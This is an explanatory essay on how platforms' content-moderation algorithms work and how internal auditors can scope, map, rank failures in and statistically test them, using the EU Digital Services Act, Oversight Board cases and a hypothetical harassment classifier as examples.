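# Internal auditing of content-moderation algorithms and its place in platform governance

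## How automated moderation works and what an internal audit examines

Content moderation means enforcing an online platform's rules about what people may post. On large platforms, software does most of it. Automated systems compare uploads with material that reviewers have already judged illegal, estimate how likely a post is to be harassment or fraud, and remove many posts that no employee has seen. An internal audit is a structured check of such a system against stated criteria. The auditors work for the company but did not build the system. They try to find out how often it makes mistakes, whom the mistakes affect, and which part of the process causes them.

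Internal audits are part of platform governance, the rules, roles and procedures a company uses to decide what it allows and to answer for those decisions. A company would audit the moderation system because there are too many decisions to recheck each one. TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 0.5% of all uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Automated tools detected and took down 152.6 million of them, and the company reinstated about 8.4 million videos after further review.

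In the European Union, platforms' accountability for moderation is partly a legal duty under the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. The act covers online services from marketplaces and app stores to social networks, pornography sites and search engines. The European Commission and national authorities share its enforcement (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026). The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to national law and, exceptionally, other EU laws, as the European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament. It regulates how platforms behave, requiring them to give users a statement of reasons when they act against their posts and to let them appeal. The heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms (VLOPs), which the Commission designates because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. Every year, these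 companies must assess the risks of their services and pay for an audit by an outside organisation.

### The path of one post

Suppose a teenager uploads a photograph of a classmate with an insulting caption. Companies differ in what happens next, but *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes a typical sequence. For this overview, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, spent two years talking to six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit.

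The platform first uses hash matching. It turns the photograph into a hash, a short string of data that serves as a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of material already judged to break the rules. A cryptographic hash would be of little use because changing the colour of one pixel changes the whole string, so platforms generally use techniques that tolerate small changes. In *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach describe perceptual hashing as the most suitable of these. A perceptual hash records features that a human viewer would notice, such as corners and shapes, so a copy with a watermark or a new border can still match.

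The same article reports that after a gunman livestreamed the murder of more than 50 people in Christchurch in March 2019, users tried to upload versions of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times within 24 hours. Facebook automatically blocked around 1.2 million of those attempts, but some 300,000 got past the block. The company also added the hashes of about 800 versions to a database it shared with other companies.

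Looser matching can cause a harmless image to match a banned one, and a malicious user can engineer such a match on purpose. The results also depend on which images staff add to the database. The Oversight Board, an independent body of human rights experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, gives an example in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. Meta had added a fake nude image resembling an American public figure but not one resembling an Indian public figure, because it relied on press coverage to decide which images to add and the Indian case had none. It added the second image only after the Board asked. An auditor who tested only the matching software would have missed this omission.

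The photograph of the classmate is new, so it matches nothing, and the platform publishes it within seconds. At about the same time, a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, scores it for harassment. Developers train classifiers on examples that people have labelled, and those labels can be unreliable. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) reports that one group of researchers questioned 10 to 15% of the human labels in two widely used datasets. An audit that grades a classifier against labels of that quality will count some correct decisions as errors and some errors as correct.

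The score has an effect only once someone sets a threshold, the level above which the system acts on the post or sends it to a person. Many systems in effect have two thresholds. The software automatically removes posts that score above the higher one. Posts that score between the two wait for a human moderator, usually still visible but perhaps with reduced reach. Lowering the removal threshold catches more abuse but also takes down more posts that the rules permit. According to Ofcom, companies have to choose how many errors of each kind they will accept and how much of one they will trade for the other.

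Whether a post is removed automatically or sent to a human reviewer can matter as much as its score. In one of its first cases, the Oversight Board examined an Instagram post from Brazil that showed symptoms of breast cancer. A classifier trained to find nudity had removed it, although Meta's rules allowed such images for medical purposes and the post had "Breast Cancer" written in Portuguese at the top. Meta then improved its detection of such context. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 pieces of content to human reviewers that the system would previously have removed.

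If the classmate's photograph goes to the review queue, it joins posts that other users have reported. Moderators rarely review posts in order of arrival, because a harmful post that is spreading fast would then wait behind older, milder ones. Meta has disclosed that it ranks posts by how likely they are to violate its rules, how fast people are sharing them and how severe the harm could be. An insult that forty schoolmates have seen may rank low and so wait longer. For the classmate, that delay is also a failure of moderation, even if the reviewer eventually makes the right decision.

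If the reviewer removes the photograph, the platform notifies the teenager who posted it, and the teenager can appeal. A further review then upholds the removal or restores the post. The European Commission says the DSA's safeguards, including appeals, have led platforms to reinstate millions of pieces of content. Appeals are an incomplete record of error because many people never appeal.

Finally, the decision may become training data. Developers use past human decisions to train the next classifier, and YouTube describes its machine learning as a way to find content similar to what it has already removed. A wrongful removal that nobody challenged can therefore become an example of a violation, and the next model will make the same mistake more consistently.

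### Models that take the written policy as input

A traditional classifier learns its rule only from thousands of labelled examples. If the company changes its definition of harassment, people have to relabel examples and engineers have to retrain the model. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can instead take the policy as text, so staff can change the rule by editing a document. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a setup in which the model receives a task instruction, the policy and the content, and returns a label, a probability and its written reasoning. The company still has to set a threshold for the probability. OpenAI has released a model, gpt-oss-safeguard, that classifies content under a policy the developer supplies.

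*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a policy in a prompt cannot fully govern a model's behaviour. Detailed policies seem to help a good deal, though. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested several models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that they had labelled by hand. Given only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts flagged. The researchers also tried replacing the policy with past decisions. The best version of this method worked about as well as the detailed policy, but took more than six times as long on models that anyone can download and run.

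The two approaches overlap in practice, since companies also train language models on past decisions. An auditor of a classifier mostly needs to check the labels. If the model reads a policy, the auditor also needs to check the exact wording in force on the day of the decision, because the same post can properly receive different labels under different policies, as *Case as Judge* (2026) points out.

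Meta is a recent example of a large platform that relies heavily on language models. In March 2026, it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and depend less on outside contractors for enforcement (Meta, 2026). People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against the disabling of an account. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators* (2026) reports that the newer tools build on large language models and add to AI that the company has used for years. Language models have already replaced half of all requests for human review, according to a later article, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. For certain types of content, Meta wants them to handle 90% of tasks by the end of 2026.

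That half is a share of the work that people used to do, not of all Meta's moderation decisions. Hash matching and older classifiers handle a great deal of content before review is considered. Meta's internal tests reportedly found that the language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. Some employees complain that the company is moving too fast and lacks adequate measures of performance, and that the models have blocked harmless posts. Meta disputes this.

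TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, Global Dating Insights reports from the company's EU disclosures for the second half of 2025. That figure covers every kind of automation, so it doesn't show the split between language models and older tools. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok continues to add users in EU*, notes that the company's moderation staff has shrunk significantly since 2024.

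### Four measures of error

On a hypothetical platform, users write 10 million posts a day, and 50,000 of them break the rule against harassment. The system automatically removes 60,000 posts, 42,000 of which broke the rule.

| Posts per day | Broke the rule | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 42,000 | 18,000 | 60,000 |
| Left up | 8,000 | 9,932,000 | 9,940,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 |

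Precision is the share of posts the system acted on that broke the rule, here 42,000 out of 60,000, or 70%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system acted on, here 42,000 out of 50,000, or 84%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the system acted on, here 18,000 out of 9,950,000, or 0.18%.

Prevalence is the share of content on the platform that breaks the rule. On this platform it is 0.5% of posts. A company can also measure prevalence by views, which gives a different figure because an abusive post may reach a million people or nobody. Facebook and YouTube both publish measures based on views.

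Three in ten removals are mistakes, even though the false positive rate is only 0.18%, because permitted posts outnumber harassing ones by 199 to 1. Precision can therefore fall even when the system hasn't changed. If harassment halved to 25,000 posts a day while recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the system would correctly remove 21,000 posts and wrongly remove about 18,000, so precision would drop to around 54%.

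A press office would prefer to cite the system's overall accuracy. The system handled 42,000 harassing posts and 9,932,000 permitted ones correctly, so 99.7% of its decisions were right. But because 99.5% of posts are fine, a system that did nothing would have been right 99.5% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore obscures both the system's value and the harm from its 26,000 daily errors.

TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. That would be impressive if it is precision, the share of removals that were correct, but it means very little if it covers all decisions, including decisions to leave a post alone. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions in the second half of the year were "confirmed as correct". This appears to be precision, which doesn't measure how much abuse the systems missed.

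Moderation on Bluesky shows how far precision and recall can differ. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that the network's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. Everything it flagged was a violation, but it missed nearly nine violations in ten. The best of the language models, Gemini 3.5, reached a recall of 0.67, but its precision was only 0.55, so almost half of its flags were wrong. The researchers judged just 2.7% of the sample unsafe, so these figures rest on fewer than thirty violations and could shift noticeably with another sample. Even so, the choice between the two systems is not only technical. Majumdar and colleagues prefer the language model based on a score that combines precision and recall, but a user whose harmless post was removed might disagree.

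A real platform can't fill in the table above from its records alone. It knows how many posts it removed, but to estimate the 50,000, people have to judge a sample that includes posts the system didn't remove.

### An early criticism: accuracy is not enough

Gorwa and colleagues argued in 2020 that even "well optimized" automated systems could make the existing problems of moderation worse, and they gave three reasons.

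One concern about automation is that it would make an already secretive practice harder to understand or audit. Language models only partly address this by writing out a reason for each decision. When Majumdar and colleagues asked models to justify their decisions by citing Bluesky's policy, Gemma 4 never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules. When two models disagreed about a post, they also tended to cite different rules. Auditors have more to read than before, but no guarantee that the stated reason produced the label.

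Their second concern was fairness, which good overall figures do not guarantee. The invented platform's precision would be 70% whether its 18,000 wrongful removals fell evenly on all users or mostly on speakers of one dialect. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that some leading detectors of toxic language were 1.5 times as likely to mark posts by Black writers as offensive.

The last objection is political. People disagree about what counts as harassment and how much permitted speech a company should remove to catch more of it. Once a company builds its answers into a model and a threshold, they start to look like engineering decisions. On the invented platform, somebody accepted 18,000 wrongful removals a day in order to catch 84% of harassment, and users who receive a removal notice will never learn that anyone made that choice.

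Gorwa and colleagues worked from public material such as press releases and journalism, and they described these problems as threats without measuring how often they occur. They also thought events like Christchurch had made automation necessary. An audit can help address their first two objections. For the third, it can at least record who chose the threshold and why, but testing the software cannot establish whether the rule itself is a good one.

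### Internal audits and other kinds of check

Companies constantly test their moderation systems, a valuable form of quality control that is easily confused with auditing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes how staff compare a model with the company's most experienced reviewers and hold it to accuracy benchmarks before it makes real decisions, then track its accuracy and look for unexpected changes. But Meta's expert teams both train and validate the models. Internal auditors come from outside the team that built the system, and they also check whether the benchmarks and reviewer decisions used to judge it are sound.

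On the invented platform, quality control would flag an overnight drop in precision from 70% to 60%. Internal auditors would ask who decided that 70% was good enough, and whether the reviewers who supply the "correct" answers apply the harassment rule as the company wrote it. They would also trace posts from the hash database to the appeals desk, because a classifier can work well even when the database is faulty and nobody clears the appeals queue. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, makes the same distinction in its map of what platforms do, which lists "audit performance" separately from training classifiers and managing appeals.

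A risk assessment covers more than the moderation software. The DSA requires a very large platform to consider each year which harms its service may cause or worsen, including some that can arise while the software works as intended. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) mentions the spread of illegal content, the protection of children and freedom of expression among the subjects. The platform writes this assessment itself. The DSA also requires an independent audit, in which an outside organisation paid by the platform checks whether the platform has met its legal duties.

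The Oversight Board decides individual cases, which can expose a failure in great detail without showing how common it is. One case concerned a Polish post that urged transgender people towards suicide in coded language, which Meta's automated systems failed to recognise. The Board concluded that platforms must audit how accurately their systems handle such references. After Meta's announcement of March 2026, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), welcomed the possible benefits but called for regular audits "based on actual performance" and for independent oversight, whether people or machines do the moderating.

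Independent researchers can also test a company's systems if they can get the data. Majumdar and colleagues could study Bluesky because the network publishes its posts and moderation labels; they collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million labels. They judged 34.6% of 1,000 unlabelled posts, chosen for their similarity to moderated ones, to be unsafe, which suggests a gap in coverage. They could not see the rules Bluesky gives its human moderators, so for the detailed part of the policy they used the rules of Hive, which supplies Bluesky's automated tools. Internal auditors can ask for the actual instructions, look up the score of any post and find out when the threshold last changed. But they report to the company whose system they are judging, and it can usually keep their findings private.

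## Planning the audit and mapping the system

An internal auditor can ask for almost any record in the company, so it is easy to collect far more than gets checked. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes organising the work into five stages, abbreviated as SMACTR: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The artifacts are documents and other records of how people built and run the system. Every stage adds more of them, and the audit report draws on them all. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditing has a longer history. They warn that the process is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

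"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" illustrates SMACTR with two invented projects, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool for screening child abuse cases, so it offers no evidence of how well the framework works in a real company. SMACTR is also designed mainly for products that have yet to launch. The harassment system on the hypothetical platform already removes 60,000 posts a day, and engineers keep changing it. Its auditors can't delay the launch, but they can study logs and appeals, which a prototype doesn't have.

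### Choosing the system and setting the scope

SMACTR starts after a company has decided what to audit. Raji and colleagues leave that choice out, saying it depends on the industry, the organisation and the audit team's resources. According to TSPA, a professional association for people who work on platform safety, practitioners usually rank risks by how severe and how likely a harm is, and often also by how many people it reaches and how frequently it recurs. Volume alone is a poor guide because the most common abuse is rarely the worst. Spam is very common but mostly a nuisance, so a company that audited its systems in order of volume would probably start with the spam filter and take a long time to reach the systems that handle more serious harms.

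The harassment system is a better candidate. Harassment can do serious harm and happens every day, and the system's mistakes silence people who broke no rule. The auditors don't yet know how many of the daily removals are wrong. Another good reason to pick a system is a recent change, such as a new model or a launch in a country whose language few reviewers can read.

In the scoping stage, auditors establish what the system is for and what the audit will cover. The product team gives them the original requirements and a statement of the principles the company says it follows. The auditors then write an ethical review, which considers whom the system is likely to affect and how, and a social impact assessment, which judges how severe those effects could be. They do little work on the software itself at this stage. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups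 to take part in the ethical review, because engineers may not notice their own assumptions. For the harassment system, participants should include people who receive a lot of abuse and people whose harmless posts are often removed.

The auditors also have to decide where the system ends. If the scope covers only the classifier, it leaves out the hash database, the guide that reviewers use to label posts, and the appeals desk.

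### Writing criteria that the system can fail

SMACTR measures a system against the company's own declared principles. Raji and colleagues acknowledge critics' complaint that such principles are vague and provide little accountability. For example, no measurement could contradict the principle "We protect our users from harassment while respecting free expression."

A usable criterion has to be more specific. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about a system's reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence. For the harassment system, such a criterion might read: "In any calendar month, at least 75% of the posts that the software removes for harassment must have broken the written rule in force that day, according to trained reviewers who check a random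 sample." With a precision of 70%, the system fails. The auditors also need a criterion for recall, because a team could meet the precision target by removing only the most blatant abuse.

Somebody has to choose the 75%, and there is no neutral way to do it. Raji and colleagues raise the same difficulty about fairness, where someone must decide how close to equal a classifier's performance across groups has to be. They note that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and they think people working on AI ethics could develop similar standards. Until then, auditors can at least insist that the company commit to a number before anyone takes the measurement, because otherwise whatever the system achieves is likely to become the standard.

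Criteria other than accuracy are also worth setting. Raji and colleagues point out that a power plant can run reliably while it pollutes. A system that moderates harassment can likewise be accurate but slow, so the auditors would also want a limit on how long posts wait for review.

Some useful criteria require no measurement of the software. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a draft of the British regulator's recommendations that is not in force, contains both good and bad criteria. Where services use hash matching to find child sexual abuse material, Ofcom recommends "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", which a company could claim about almost any configuration. But Ofcom also recommends that the company review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of how it chose that balance. An auditor can check the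 record and its date to see whether the company has done so.

The same draft recommends that large or risky services set targets for the speed and accuracy of their moderation. It gives no figures, so a company could pass by setting easy targets. Auditors should therefore examine the targets as well as the results.

### Mapping who does what

In the mapping stage, the auditors find out how the system works in practice and who is responsible for each part, but they do not yet test it. They read the records of earlier versions and interview the people who build and operate the system. These interviews, which Raji and colleagues call an ethnographic field study, produce transcripts or a report of the main findings. The stage also produces a map of the system, a list of the people involved, and the start of an analysis of what could go wrong.

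On the hypothetical platform, the auditors would follow a post from upload to appeal and ask at each step who can change the outcome. They might find that one team maintains the hash database, another trains the classifier, policy staff write the harassment rule, and a contractor employs the reviewers. Suppose the policy staff narrow the rule so that users may insult politicians more freely. They update the public rules, but a different department is responsible for the labelling guide and keeps the old wording. Reviewers keep marking such insults as harassment, and the classifier keeps learning from their labels. Raji and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson on this kind of failure, in which each decision looks correct in its own context but the decisions interact to cause problems.

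Interviews can also reveal choices that auditors would be unlikely to learn about from a performance report. For example, an engineer might explain that a predecessor lowered the removal threshold before an election and nobody raised it again.

### Ranking the possible failures

By now the auditors have a long list of concerns and limited time. They can use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide which to test first. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces the method to a US military procedure of 1949, which Ford brought to the car industry in the 1970s. For each part of the system, the analysts write down how it could fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have.

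The analysts then score each failure for severity, likely frequency and how hard it would be to detect. In a common version, they score each of the three from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats ranking as an extension of the method, called FMECA (the C stands for criticality), but people often use the shorter name, FMEA, for both.

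Here is how the auditors might score four possible failures of the harassment system. A high detection score means the failure is hard to notice.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in the hash database | Software removes every copy of a permitted image | 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 |
| Outdated labelling guide | Reviewers and classifier apply an old rule | 6 | 6 | 7 | 252 |
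| Threshold changed without review | Removals or missed abuse jump overnight | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |
| Appeal decisions never reach the training data | Next classifier repeats errors that staff have already corrected | 5 | 8 | 8 | 320 |

The missing appeal decisions come first because they are hard to notice. Each appeal looks like a success, since the user gets the post back, and the team that trains the classifier may never hear about it. An outdated guide is also hard to spot, because reviewers who all use it will agree with one another, and checking their consistency won't reveal the problem. The unreviewed threshold change sounds the most alarming, but it comes last because a sudden jump in removals is easy to see.

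Multiplying the scores can give a catastrophic failure the same priority as a trivial one. For example, a catastrophic failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets a priority of 40, and so does a trivial one with scores of 2, 4 and 5. Auditors should look separately at anything with a very high severity score, whatever its overall priority.

Threshold changes made during a crisis also deserve higher priority than a score of 72 would give them. At the start of the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content from the region under four policies, including those on hate speech and on bullying and harassment. According to the Oversight Board, this made Meta less likely to miss violations but also led to drastic removal of permitted posts about the conflict. In one case, software removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa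 Hospital and then rejected the user's appeal, with no human review at either step. Meta lowered the thresholds deliberately, so "changed without review" may be unfair. An auditor would still want to know who approved the change, what evidence they had of its likely effect on permitted posts, and when the thresholds went back up.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later, when it had three views and no user reports. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a hash database of content connected with criminal organisations, and Meta's software was removing the copies it found.

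As a safeguard, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter that database, but this failed to keep the cartoon out. The user's appeal also failed, because Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on incitement to violence. Of the 215 users who appealed the cartoon's removal, 210 (98%) won, yet the cartoon stayed in the database, where it could still match new copies. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but nobody had reviewed the entry when the Board brought the case to the company's attention about a month later.

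The 98% covers only people who appealed. Meta eventually reversed all the other removals too, so the entry was in effect wrong every time. The public doesn't know how many removals there were. Meta checked the total at length but barred the Oversight Board from disclosing it, saying that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching systems. Pan and colleagues warn that failure rates can't be calculated from accounts of incidents without a denominator. Here the denominator exists but is confidential, though an internal auditor could ask for it.

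Meta also did not measure the accuracy of its hash databases for each content policy. The Board recommended that it publish these error rates, re-examine entries with many successful appeals, and limit how long a wrong entry could remain once identified for review. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that no single team ran all the databases and that it would have to introduce improvements gradually. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a cluster of images after a small number of successful appeals so that people can review them again. For some established databases, staff already pulled out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

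Meta refused to publish error rates for each policy, arguing that they could cause confusion without context, partly because a later step in the process may correct an early mistake. That is a fair point about moderation in general, but the later steps had done little to correct the mistake with the cartoon.

The auditors of the hypothetical platform gave a wrong hash entry a detection score of 5 because they expected appeals to reveal it. After reading about the cartoon, they might reconsider, because an alert hardly counts as detection if nobody acts on it. Raising the score to 8 would increase the priority from 160 to 256, just above that of the outdated labelling guide.

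One change of opinion can reorder the list, which is a little worrying. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes attempts to make the scoring less subjective with machine learning. It notes, however, that such models need good failure data, which may not exist, and that language models estimate the scores inconsistently. Auditors would do better to write down the reason for each score so that others can dispute it.

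FMEA is also poor at finding failures that involve several parts of a system, because each row of the table treats its failure as if the other safeguards worked. If the labelling guide is out of date and someone adds a wrong image to the hash database, reviewers who follow the guide will reject the appeals, the appeal success rate will stay low, and no alert will go off. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes FMEA as complementary to system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines how people and machines control one another across the whole system. The paper reports finding no study of what machine-learning practitioners thought of using FMEA for social and ethical risks, so the case for FMEA here rests mostly on its record in other kinds of engineering.

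### Collecting the records

In the artifact collection stage, the auditors write a checklist of the documents that should exist, and the product team supplies them. Some are often missing or scattered across departments. Raji and colleagues suggest that the auditors may require the team to write the missing ones retrospectively, or help write them. A document written for the audit is weaker evidence than one written at the time of the decision, so it should carry the date it was actually written.

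For the harassment system, the checklist would include at least these records:

| Record | What the auditors can find out |
|---|---|
| Policy versions | Which rule applied on the day of a decision |
| Labelling guides | What reviewers and labellers actually had to follow |
| Datasheets | Where the training examples came from and who labelled them |
| Model cards | What developers built the classifier for, and how well it works for different groups |
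| Model and prompt versions | Which system made a particular decision |
| Threshold history | Who changed a threshold, when and on what evidence |
| Logs | The score, action, reviewer's decision and appeal result for each post |
| Supplier contracts | Whether the company may inspect and test what it buys |

Datasheets and model cards are standard forms for describing a dataset and a model, and filling them out can expose a problem before anyone runs a test. For their hypothetical smile detector, Raji and colleagues filled out a datasheet for a well-known collection of celebrity photographs. The gender labels looked fairly balanced, but about 78% of the people were 45 or younger. A datasheet for the harassment classifier might similarly show that nearly all its examples came from adults writing in English, and the platform should know that before relying on the classifier to protect Portuguese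 teenagers.

Supplier contracts are easy to forget. A platform may buy its classifier from one company, as Bluesky does with Hive's automated tools, and hire reviewers through another. If the contract doesn't let the platform see the labelling guide or test the model, the auditors can't do so either. According to Raji and colleagues, internal auditors in finance typically have unrestricted access to outsourced operations as well as the company's own records. A platform could negotiate the same right when it signs the contract.

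The version records matter because moderation systems change often. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold once someone alters a prompt, a policy or a model, so the company should document each change and retest the affected parts. If the platform used a language model that reads its harassment policy, editing one sentence of the policy could change thousands of decisions without any change to the model, and an audit from the week before would be out of date.

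Even a complete set of documents proves only that people wrote things down. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions in checklists because they encourage box-ticking. Engineers asked "Do you review threshold changes?" will say yes. An auditor learns more by asking them to describe the last change and then comparing their account with the logs.

### From testing to the final report

The auditors then test the system, starting with the failures ranked highest in the FMEA. They measure error rates on samples of posts and try inputs designed to make the system fail. To check the hash database, they could add a harmless picture to a test copy, simulate a run of successful appeals and see whether the alert reaches someone who can delete the entry. They use the results to chart each risk as high, medium or low, based on its likelihood and severity. They also correct the guesses in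 the FMEA that turned out to be wrong.

In the reflection stage, the audit team compares the results with the criteria set at the start of the audit. They work with the engineers on a plan for fixing the problems, and they assemble a history file that someone else could use to reconstruct the main decisions. They then write a summary report for the company's leadership.

Raji and colleagues write that reflection could lead the company to abandon a product, as it might with their child abuse screening tool. That is less realistic for a live moderation system. If the platform switched off its harassment software, 42,000 abusive posts a day would stay up until someone dealt with them. The auditors can recommend a higher threshold or more human review, but some version of the system will almost certainly keep running while the company makes repairs.

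### What an outsider could not see at X

X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually good case for judging how much access to internal records adds to an audit, because it has published much of the code for its recommender system, the software that selects and ranks the posts in a user's timeline. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the version from September 2025. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one had inspected source code directly.

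The repository has roughly 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish. Bekavac and Mayer started with the finished timeline and traced each decision backwards until they reached its source or the published code ended. They found 13 dead ends, where code on the live path depends on a model, a list or a setting that X had not released.

X's published code leaves out information that an outsider would need to assess its moderation. The code can attach labels from Grok, the company's language model, to each post, and four filters can then remove posts labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent. The filters are public, but X has not published Grok's prompts or any definition of "spam", so an outsider cannot tell whether that label is fair or how many legitimate posts it removes. It is also unclear whether the filters are on, because the published default is off but X sets the real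 value elsewhere. The 30 weights that determine which kinds of engagement push a post up the timeline all have a published default of zero, so an outsider cannot learn their real values from the code either.

Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 parameters in released code that the current timeline no longer uses, including one that once helped posts by verified authors appear. If they had not checked for this, they would have reported on mechanisms that X had stopped using. Internal auditors can make this mistake if they rely on an outdated system diagram.

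Bekavac and Mayer compare their list of dead ends with SMACTR. The list is roughly what SMACTR's mapping and collection stages would produce if the auditors could not speak to the engineers or see the live settings. An employee with the right permissions could check whether the Grok filters were running and read the prompt. The study covers a recommender system, not all of X's moderation, and it leaves out a rewritten version of the code that X published in January 2026. Reading code also can't show how often a filter acts.

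Even an auditor with full access to the system cannot be sure of reproducing a language model's original decision, because the model may label the same post differently the second time. The company therefore has to save each label when the model produces it, along with the versions of the model and prompt.

### Independence

The main advantage of an internal audit is access, and the main drawback is that the auditors work for the company. Raji and colleagues write that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit", and that staying objective is hard. They worry that audits could become exercises in reputation management. They cite evidence that internal auditing helps to control risk in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, but add that it is only one part of a larger system of checks in those industries. It would be unwise to expect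 the same results from a platform that audits itself and has no outside oversight.

Bekavac and Mayer had no such loyalty to X, but they could study only what X chose to publish. An internal auditor could count all the wrongful removals in a case like the Colombian cartoon but then come under pressure to leave the total out of the report, in which case the auditor's better access would do little for the public.

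Companies can reduce the pressure in fairly ordinary ways. The auditors should be able to read logs and draw their own samples, because a team that selects the evidence for its own audit can leave out the embarrassing parts. Product managers should have no say in the auditors' pay or promotion, and the auditors should report to someone senior to the people they are auditing. Ofcom's draft code recommends that large services with several kinds of risk have an internal function to give independent assurance that their safety measures work. This function would report to the body in overall charge of the service or to an audit committee, which should consider its findings. An existing internal audit department could do the job.

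In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 41 of the DSA requires every very large online platform to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations, with enough authority and resources to monitor whether the company obeys the act. The head of this function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body and may warn it about risks or breaches. The company cannot remove the head without that body's approval. The management body must also prevent conflicts of interest and review the company's policies on systemic risk at least once a year.

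Article 41's protection against removal is useful, but a compliance function is not an internal audit. Compliance officers must ensure that the company identifies and reports its systemic risks and takes effective measures against them. Article 41 does not require them to sample removed posts or inspect threshold histories, so a company could have an impeccable reporting line and still never test its harassment classifier properly. The protection also covers only the head of the compliance function, so a junior auditor with an unwelcome finding would have to look elsewhere for help. Even the head's protection is limited, because the management body that must approve the dismissal is part of the same company.

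The compliance officers also organise and supervise the company's part in the yearly independent audit, which covers their own work. X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), for example, lists all seven paragraphs of Article 41 among the obligations audited. The outside auditor makes the final judgement.

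## Measuring how often the system is wrong

The auditors of the hypothetical platform committed to a minimum precision of 75% before measuring anything. To check whether the harassment system meets it, they need people to judge posts the software has already processed. The 10 million posts from a single day are too many to judge, so the auditors judge a sample and calculate how far the result may be from the truth. This is easy for posts the software removed but surprisingly hard for those it left up.

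### Why precision is cheap and recall is costly

The platform logs the 60,000 posts it removes each day. The auditors draw 1,000 of them at random, and reviewers find that 700 broke the rule, so the estimated precision is 70%. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate like this and the true value, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so the confidence interval is 67% to 73%. If the auditors drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true precision. The whole interval from this sample is below the required 75%, so the system fails.

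Meta estimates precision in much the same way. According to Meta's *Precision*, reviewers relabel samples of the content the company acted on, and it reports the result as a 95% range. Two people may judge the same item, with a third to break ties. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision for the first half of 2026 as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

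To estimate recall, the auditors also need to know how many violations the software missed among 9,940,000 posts. About 8,000 of these posts (0.08%) broke the rule, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about eight. Each violation in the sample represents 994 posts on the platform, and small counts vary a lot by chance. For a count of eight, the usual 95% Poisson interval for rare events runs from 3.45 to 15.76.

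| | Violations in the sample | Estimated number missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 3.45 | 3,430 | 42,000 / 45,430 = 92% |
| Estimate | 8 | 7,950 | 42,000 / 49,950 = 84% |
| Upper limit | 15.76 | 15,670 | 42,000 / 57,670 = 73% |

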